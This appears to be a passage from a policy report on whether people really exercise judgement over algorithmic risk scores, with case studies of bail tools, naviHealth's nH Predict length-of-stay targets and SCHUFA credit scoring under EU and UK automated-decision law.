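The tool makes more mistakes than the judge at the court's threshold, but fewer of both kinds at a higher one. A study like the Dane County one would find the tool worse than the judge, while a study like Angelova and colleagues' would find it better. The Dane County data don't show whether a higher threshold would improve the PSA in this way, but the court's framework may be as much at fault as the scores.

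The studies also tested different tools. The city had developed its own and tested it on its own defendants, while the PSA uses the same formula everywhere. The city study counted missed court dates and new arrests together, while the main Dane County result counts only new crimes. If judges vary as much as they did in the city, a trial with one judge or a few could easily have included someone unusually good.

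The city study also did not test whether the tool helped judges, because all of them saw it. They might have done even worse without it. The Dane County trial did compare judges with and without the tool, and found little benefit. An organisation deciding whether to give staff a score needs a test like the Dane County one. The city study is more useful for deciding how much freedom staff should have to depart from a score once they have it.

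Results from one court may not carry over to another. Imai and colleagues describe a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. In 52.7% of cases where judges did not see the PSA, and 46.1% of cases where they did, they set cash bail although the PSA favoured release. Overrides mostly made decisions harsher in Utah, whereas in Dane County they mostly made them more lenient.

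### What a recommendation adds to a score

Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received recommendations, but only for cases below a certain score, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). Albright used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score. Near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%.

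The recommendation gave judges no new prediction, so something else must have changed their decisions. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging to them. If a released defendant commits a crime, part of the blame can fall on the recommendation rather than on the judge who followed it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual rate, and misconduct rates changed little. Judges can therefore agree with a tool more often because they want protection from criticism, without making better decisions.

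Judges in Kentucky more often overrode the recommended default with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white, according to work by Albright summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). These overrides widened racial gaps in detention, whereas call screeners in Allegheny County narrowed the gap that their tool alone would have produced. Angelova and colleagues cite several studies, including Stevenson's earlier study of risk assessment in Kentucky, to show how often judges in criminal courts override recommendations.

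### Overrides that serve another goal

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the gains in public safety that its designers had expected.

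Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may consider several goals. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that someone so young deserves a shorter sentence. Sparing a high-scoring young person looks like a mistake if the only measure is new crime.

Suppose a judge gives shorter sentences to 100 young people whose scores imply that 40 will reoffend, and 40 do. If the judge thought they were safer than their scores implied, the judge was wrong. But if the judge thought young people deserve less punishment, the outcome doesn't count against that view, because the judge may have agreed with the scores. It then matters whether the law allows that goal and whether leniency is worth any additional crime.

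It is harder to defend judges' departures from the score by pointing to other goals in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also checked whether the weaker judges might have cared more about serious crime. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

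A judge can also agree with the score but doubt that the recommended action would help. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen without bail, not what bail would change. Some people would commit a crime with or without bail, and cash bail might make others more likely to commit one. The Dane County study also leaves out the effect of bail, because it counts cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have committed a new crime without it, even if bail didn't prevent the crime.

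### Records for testing an organisation's own staff

Most organisations that use risk scores couldn't repeat either study, because they don't keep the right records. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, recommend clarifying the procedures for overrides and monitoring their use and effects. To test whether overrides improve decisions, an organisation would need to record:

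- the score, recommendation, threshold and version of the tool for every case, including cases where staff did not see them
- who made the decision, when, and how the case reached that person
- the decision itself, any conditions attached, and what the person knew that the tool did not
- the reason for any override, including whether the person disagreed with the prediction, doubted that the action would work or had another goal
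- the outcome over the same fixed period for every case where staff let the person go or took no action

Staff need to write their reasons before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, a failed prediction can easily turn into a deliberate act of mercy.

How cases are assigned matters just as much, because if a manager gives the hardest cases to the best staff, those staff may appear to be the worst. Assigning cases by rota or at random avoids this. The organisation should also record its capacity on the day of each decision. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, found that caseworkers in homelessness services shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it became free, so a change in overrides may reflect the number of free places rather than better judgement.

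Comparing individual staff requires many decision-makers and many cases. Angelova and colleagues left out judges with fewer than 100 cases and still couldn't measure most of the remaining judges precisely. A smaller organisation could instead hide the score in a random half of cases and compare the two halves. Even then, it would need roughly 5,000 cases in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the misconduct rate from 15% to 17%.

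If hiding the score seems unfair, the organisation can randomly choose which of two equally accurate models' scores to show staff. Lee and colleagues did this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The two models put more than 70% of applicants in different score bands, but showing admissions officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This kind of test shows whether staff follow the score, but not whether their decisions are right.

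Some organisations can also observe the missing outcomes directly, as a bank does when it checks a sample of cases below its alert threshold. A court can't release a random sample of the people its judges would detain without putting others at risk, so it has to rely on differences between judges or on randomising what the judges see.

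## Care after hospital: staff targets tied to an algorithm's prediction

Case managers at naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for insurers, could argue for a longer stay than an algorithm predicted, just as a bail judge may depart from a score for any reason. But naviHealth measured how closely their patients' stays matched the prediction.

The algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility. It doesn't estimate the risk of a bad outcome, so it isn't strictly a risk score. This report includes it because staff were judged partly on whether they kept to its forecast.

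Much of the public evidence comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman wrote for the health news outlet STAT in 2023, which are reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The reporters used internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of whom were anonymous.

### What nH Predict forecasts

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer covers them for a fixed payment per person, so shorter stays in nursing facilities save the insurer money. A stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Nursing homes have the opposite incentive,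 and for decades some kept patients longer than necessary.

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. A case manager using naviHealth's nH Predict software enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other illnesses, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million and predicts the length of stay and discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

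How long earlier patients stayed is a proxy for how long this patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that stays also depend on family support and what people can afford. An average is also a poor estimate for anyone sicker than the average patient. NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy. Several former employees still found the tool useful for understanding patients and blamed the way the company applied it.

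### From 3% to 1%

Internal documents show that in 2022 case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. The target applied to a manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days.

The 2023 target included patients who left early, either because they returned to hospital or because they chose to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. If the earlier target left them out, the change was less severe than it looks, because their short stays offset long ones.

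Even so, a 1% limit is very tight. Suppose a manager handles 600 patients a year, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. The prediction is right on average, individual needs vary around it with a standard deviation of eight days, and everyone stays exactly as long as necessary. By chance alone, the manager would miss a 3% target in about 6% of years and a 1% target in about 30%. If the predictions were 5% too short, the manager would miss the 1% target in about 98% of years unless they sent some patients home too early.

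Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Those who repeatedly sought longer stays had to explain themselves, and managers questioned whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, which included the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. She blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. Because her goals covered more than length of stay, her case doesn't show that departing from the prediction was enough to get someone fired.

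UnitedHealth says it neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged staff to do so. It says medical directors make all adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that the tool helps families and facilities plan. In KFF Health News's *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a spokesperson said the predictions "are estimates only". The company also says the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and never governed an individual patient's care.

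### The cost of disagreeing

The company's statement that doctors made the final decisions could be true even if staff felt unable to disagree. Case managers, who knew the patients best but had a target to meet, gathered the records, ran the algorithm and chose whether to press for more days or recommend a denial. One of naviHealth's doctors, who might know little about the patient, then made the decision.

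In 2021 employees complained that doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip, against the case managers' recommendations. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read the whole file.

A case manager who asked for more days had extra work, did worse against the target and might have to talk to a supervisor, and the doctor would probably refuse the request anyway. Recommending a denial avoided all of this unless the patient appealed. Lynch said supervisors tracked each case manager's appeals and told her that she had too many.

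Workload added to the pressure, because accepting the predicted date takes less time than making a case against it. One case manager, who had 27 patients and up to 40 in a busy week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A training document told staff that if a nurse thought a patient was unsafe to leave, they could explain that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

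For some groups of patients, naviHealth's frontline reviewers could recommend care but not approve it. Until November 2023, for example, only doctors could approve rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes, and they usually refused it, according to one current and one former employee. The company disputed this and said that complex cases needed a doctor. When it lifted the restriction, it said an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of these cases.

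### What the Senate found

The Senate subcommittee obtained figures on how often UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, initially refused requests to admit Medicare Advantage patients to three kinds of facility. Insurers don't have to publish these figures.

| Year | All three | Nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
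| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

The company's denial rate for all types of care barely moved, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, so regulators who saw only this overall rate would have missed the change.

These figures cover requests for admission, whereas the staff targets concerned how long patients stayed once admitted, so the figures don't measure the effect of the targets or of nH Predict. However, a 2022 company presentation said that staff used nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that this wording was a mistake if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. Two naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the company had used the algorithm to screen admission requests until mid-2023.

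Something else must have contributed to the rise. The company said in a sworn statement in a later lawsuit that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. Yet those hospitals account for about 40% of the additional denials between 2019 and 2022. Humana, another large insurer, had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities fell from 7.1% to 6.3% over the same period. CVS's rate was 19.7% in 2022, higher than UnitedHealthcare's.

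The subcommittee found the rise troubling whether software or people caused it. Newer inspector general reports on denials have since prompted senators to ask all three insurers for more records, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal).

### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the claim was spreading again as breaking news in September 2026. But the figure seems to describe only the denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of these were reversed, as Zachary (2026)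 explains in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 80 patients appeal and 72 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has reviewed the other 920 denials. The error rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 7.2%, if those 920 were all correct, to 99.2%, if they were all wrong.

The appealed cases aren't a fair sample either. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a lawyer or a determined relative. In 2022, Medicare Advantage patients challenged fewer than 10% of refused requests for advance approval. That figure covers all kinds of care, so the appeal rate may differ when an insurer ends a nursing stay.

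Reviewing a sample of all denials gives a better estimate of how often denials are wrong. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's rules. That is far below 90%, but it would still mean about 85,000 wrongful refusals a year. The figure is not specific to nH Predict.

A denial can be wrong even if the patient loses an appeal. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, while she still couldn't put weight on the leg. She lost two appeals before a judge ordered the insurer to pay for her whole stay, which lasted nearly three months and cost almost $40,000.

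Patients who win an appeal may also get only a few more days of care. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. NaviHealth said a second denial can be justified, for example once a patient's home has a wheelchair ramp.

### What Medicare requires

Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same basic care as traditional Medicare, which pays for up to 100 days in a nursing facility if a patient qualifies. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, which blanket rules can't replace.

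CMS applied the same principle to software in a rule that took effect in January 2024. Insurers must decide whether care is necessary "based on the circumstances of the specific individual", and can't rely on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. CMS told STAT that an insurer may use software to help predict a length of stay, but can't end payment based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

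The rule plainly forbids an insurer from stopping payment just because a patient has reached day 17. It is harder to apply when a doctor reviews the file but the recommendation in it comes from someone trying to meet a 1% target. The Senate subcommittee criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a predicted stay from influencing the individual assessment. It recommended requiring the committees that oversee insurers' approval policies to write rules for this.

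### The Lokken case

Patients and families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023 in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. They allege that the companies used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care, according to the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that these two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win even if the algorithm was accurate. European and UK law raise a similar question about how much a person is really involved in a credit decision.

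No court has decided whether the allegations are true. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the promised review. On 1 September 2026, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer. The company wanted to add the defence that courts can't revisit prices filed with a regulator.

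The case isn't yet a certified class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In its September order, the court invited both sides to propose later deadlines, so these dates may have moved.

### Records that would reveal the pressure

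In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff, including medical directors, who recommend care after hospital. The order also covers the tool's purpose, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company doesn't have to produce the source code. The court didn't consider the code relevant to the contract claims, and it wouldn't show the pressure on staff that the plaintiffs allege.

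Formal documents may not show all of it either. The subcommittee warned that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to appear in code or official communications. An investigator would want to see:

- **Dates for every patient:** the predicted discharge, any request for more days, the doctor's answer and the day payment ended. If patients' needs determine the length of stay, the end dates should be spread around the prediction. A sharp peak on the predicted day would suggest that staff are following the algorithm.
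- **Staff records:** each version of the target, with appraisals, pay, retraining and dismissals. These would show whether people who asked for more days fared worse than colleagues with similar patients.
- **Working conditions:** caseloads, and how long each doctor had a file open before deciding.
- **Messages and meeting slides:** what supervisors said about targets, extensions and appeals.
- **Later outcomes:** returns to hospital, appeals at every stage, and an independent review of a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

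The tool's measured accuracy would be a poor substitute for these records. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients have to leave that day because they can't afford to stay, and the prediction appears correct. Rewarding staff for matching the forecast also makes a match useless as evidence that the forecast was right, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

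## Credit scores: when European and UK law counts the score as the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a credit bureau is itself making a decision if lenders rely heavily enough on its score. Credit bureaus argue that they only supply scores and that lenders decide whether to lend, much as UnitedHealth argues that its doctors decide when care ends and that its software only helps them.

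### From the bureau to the lender

A credit bureau collects records of how people have handled their bills and debts, and uses them to estimate how likely each person is to pay in future. Germany's largest bureau, SCHUFA, holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. When someone applies for a loan or a phone contract, the company usually sends SCHUFA an enquiry and receives a score.

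Until recently, SCHUFA used about 250 pieces of data and produced separate scores for six industries. People who asked for their own score saw a "base score" that didn't match the ones lenders used. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a single score from 0 to 999, which applicants and lenders both see. It adds up points for 12 criteria, such as missed payments, recent credit enquiries and the age of the person's oldest credit card. Someone with no missed payments on record gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a missed payment gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA gives no score to anyone with an unsettled missed payment. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028, and about a quarter of the companies that used them had switched by March 2026.

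The score leaves out much of what a lender needs to know. According to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, SCHUFA stores information only about whether people keep to their contracts, while other firms collect data on jobs, income and wealth. A score of 700 therefore doesn't show whether an applicant can afford another €300 a month. A lender can combine the score with the applicant's income, spending and history as a customer in its own model. It then sets a threshold and decides which applications its staff will read. The more weight a lender gives to its own information, the harder it is to argue that the bureau made the decision.

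### The SCHUFA judgment

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered them trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection regulator rejected her complaint, and she sued the regulator in Wiesbaden. The court there asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

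Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects. An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

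For Article 22 to cover SCHUFA, the score had to be a decision, SCHUFA had to produce it by automated means alone, and it had to affect the person significantly. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To establish a significant effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

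The court wanted to close a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so applicants could be left without the explanation they were entitled to.

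Under this reasoning, only the bureau's step has to be fully automated. The bureau can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a bank employee reads the score and signs the refusal, because the employee may draw strongly on the score.

However, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU did not examine any loan files itself, and a court that hears different evidence about a different lender could reach the opposite result.

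### What the applicant can find out

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Yet the information the bureau later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation given to such a customer must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. One suitable method is to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

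Suppose an applicant has 600 points under SCHUFA's new score and the lender's threshold is 650. She settled a missed payment a year ago, so she has 135 points for that criterion. With no missed payment she would have had 264, and her total of 729 would have been high enough. If nothing else changed, waiting another year would bring her only to 617. She can see from this that the missed payment kept her below the threshold and that waiting a year may not be enough. She also has a reason to check whether the missed payment was really hers.

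A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National laws can't include a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA in October 2026. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. But Rijo (2026) explains in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that, under the court's reasoning, SCHUFA must tell a customer what rating it gave each kind of data and how much each rating counted if a company's choice to accept or reject that customer really depended on the score. SCHUFA can't refuse by claiming secrecy in general terms. However, the judges doubted whether this right covers the old base score, which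 SCHUFA calculated only for people who asked about themselves.

### Proving that a lender relied on the score

Applicants have often struggled to show that a score decided their case. A German ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), holds that the mere possibility that a score influenced a lender isn't enough to show this. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), Munich's higher regional court likewise found that claimants had no claim against SCHUFA's scoring unless they could point to a decision based mainly on the score.

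This requirement follows from the CJEU's reasoning but is hard on applicants because the evidence is in the lender's files. The Federal Court of Justice addressed the problem in its October judgments. It named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers, Rijo reports. The Dresden court now has to examine each score separately.

An Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. In September 2025 the authority ruled that the credit bureau involved, KSV1870, had made an automated decision that no exception justified, because the bureau had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no consent.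 The authority banned it from scoring this customer for automated decisions unless the customer agreed.

The same authority accepted that the energy supplier's automated screening was necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling the customer too little. A company that uses a score can therefore qualify for an exception that the bureau does not.

Regulators can also fine companies for poor explanations. In the same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for using standard phrases to answer people whose credit card applications it had automatically rejected. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), an €825 million fine against Uber also concerned automated decisions under Article 22.

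Germany has since given bureaus a possible exception. Section 37a of its data protection law, which took effect on 20 November 2026, allows automated decisions based on scores under certain conditions. In their joint position, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026), the German regulators say that the section only lifts the ban in Article 22, so bureaus and lenders still need a separate legal basis for using the data. The regulators also want companies to take the section's conditions into account even when staff make the final decision and the score only informs it.

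### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 mainly restricts decisions that no person makes. The EU's AI Act also regulates how people work with AI systems when a person makes the decision. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud.

Article 14 sets duties for the provider, the company that develops the system. As DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises it, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

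- understand its abilities and limits, and interpret its output
- notice when something is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard or override an output, and stop the system if necessary

In a lending system, human oversight might mean a screen that shows what lowered the score and lets staff approve the loan anyway. How much the provider must build depends on the risk, how independently the system works and where people use it.

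Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A lender could break this rule by forbidding its junior staff to override the system, even if the system has a good override function. Some deployers must also describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of the system's effects on people's rights before they start using it.

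The provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but doesn't have to show that they resist it. The EDPS considers several common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 22 already applies, and it covers automated processing of every kind. A lender that adds up points from a fixed table may not be using AI as the Act defines it, but it can still be making automated decisions.

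### The UK rules

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, and replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

| | EU | UK since 5 February 2026 |
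|---|---|---|
| Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Banned unless an exception applies | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Decisions using sensitive data, such as health records | Tighter limits | Tighter limits |
| Human intervention and the right to contest | Required where an exception applies | Required |
| Can a bureau's score be the decision? | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on it | Unsettled |

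The last row is unsettled because UK courts don't have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020, though they may take them into account.

Under Article 22A, a decision is fully automated if no person has a "meaningful" involvement in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. Article 22B limits the use of sensitive data. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

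Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards in Article 22C stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. An applicant can therefore have fewer rights under these rules when a reviewer has read the file than when nobody has. That is reasonable if the reviewer really considers the application, but if the reviewer only confirms the score, the applicant loses the safeguards without getting a real review.

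However, the UK rules reduce the temptation to exaggerate a person's role in decisions. An EU lender without an exception has a strong reason to do this, because it can automate lawfully only by involving a person. A UK lender can usually admit that its process is automatic and provide the safeguards. But it has to explain the logic of its decisions clearly, and LOTI expects in *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's councils, that this may discourage many organisations from using the new freedom to automate.

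The word "meaningful" therefore matters a great deal. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. In its earlier guidance on AI, the regulator already asks for more than a token check. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it with other information rather than apply it routinely.

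Public bodies may also have a duty to take reasonable steps to get the information they need before they decide. The duty comes from a 1976 case in which the education secretary had ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for them in time without the teachers' help, and he lost because he had not found out whether it could.

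Huq argues that when AI materially influences an official's decision, those steps should include checking whether the tool is suitable and reliable, and that reading the individual file would not be enough. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the same duty to councils, and warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the source and quality of the key data.

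The duty is not very demanding at present, because judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at stake. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because an official who relies heavily on a tool can't decide rationally without knowing whether it works. The duty binds only public authorities, so it would apply to a council that used credit scores to award hardship loans but not to a private bank.

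### A loan desk that follows the score in 98% of cases

Suppose a lender handles 10,000 loan applications a year and receives a credit bureau's score for each one. Its policy recommends refusing applicants who score below 600 and approving the rest. 9,000 applicants score 600 or more, and 1,000 score less. Staff follow the recommendation in 9,800 cases, or 98%. In each of the other 200, they either approve someone who scored below 600 or refuse someone who scored 600 or more.

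| Invented loan desk | Staff depart from the score only to refuse | Staff depart from the score only to lend |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring applicants refused | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| High-scoring applicants refused | 200 of 9,000 (2%) | 0 of 9,000 (0%) |
| Overall agreement | 98% | 98% |

If staff override the score only to refuse, a low score always ends in refusal, which closely matches the finding in the SCHUFA case. If they override it only to lend, one low-scoring applicant in five gets a loan, and the bureau has a much stronger argument that its score wasn't decisive. The CJEU set no percentage, so a court could still disagree.

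Even the 80% figure may combine groups of applicants whom staff treated differently. For example, staff might have refused all 600 people who scored below 500 and lent to half of the 400 who scored from 500 to 599. The score would then look decisive only for the first group.

A court or regulator has to look at how the desk works, because the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether staff are exercising judgement. A careful reviewer would usually agree with a good score, so high agreement doesn't prove that staff are copying it. The 200 departures may not involve human judgement at all, since the lender's software might automatically approve existing customers with low scores.

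| Fact about the desk | The score is probably deciding | A person is probably deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 seconds per application | 15 minutes for each low-scoring application |
| Information | The score and the amount requested | Also the reasons for the score, income, spending and the applicant's own explanation |
| Authority | Only a manager can approve a loan below 600 | Staff can approve loans of up to €10,000 below 600 |
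| Records | The final outcome | Also the reviewer's reasons, whether they agreed with the score or not |

Proper review need not take much staff time. Reviewing the 1,000 low-scoring applications for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours a year, less than a sixth of a full-time job. Spending 40 seconds on each of the 10,000 applications would take 111 hours and achieve very little.

Extra time doesn't help staff who have nothing to compare the score with. Call screeners in Allegheny County could correct faulty scores partly because they still had the details of the call and the family's original records. A loan officer who sees only a score of 540 can't tell whether it reflects years of unpaid bills or one disputed phone bill.

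Staff need the authority to overrule a system in practice as well as in their job description. NaviHealth's case managers could ask for longer patient stays, but did worse against their targets when those requests were granted. DLA Piper describes a less obvious pressure, where staff have to justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it. If staff must write a page of reasons to approve a loan for someone who scores below 600, but can refuse it with a click, they will tend to refuse when they are busy.

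If the facts in the middle column are true, the lender's refusals are automated decisions in substance, whoever signs them. In the EU, the lender needs an exception to Article 22, and the bureau needs one of its own. In the UK, the lender may continue but must give applicants the safeguards in Article 22C. If the lender's system counts as AI under the AI Act, the desk will also fall short of Article 26 from December 2027, because its staff lack the authority to oversee the system.

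If the facts in the right-hand column are true, the lender has a good case that its own decisions fall outside Article 22, and UK applicants have no claim to the Article 22C safeguards. The bureau could still be making an automated decision if the lender's staff, after reading everything, almost always let a low score decide the outcome.

Most real desks would have a mixture of these facts. Information and authority matter most, because a reviewer who lacks either can't really decide, however much time they have. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the process is automated, although it offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. A lender whose staff followed the score in 98% of cases would then need evidence that the process wasn't automated. If it recorded reasons only for the 200 decisions that departed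 from the score, it would have no evidence that anyone considered the other 9,800 applications.

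## Which working practices keep the judgement with people

Under European and UK data protection law, it matters whether a person is really involved in a decision. Green doubts that such involvement protects people reliably. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 require that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

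### Why human checks may fail

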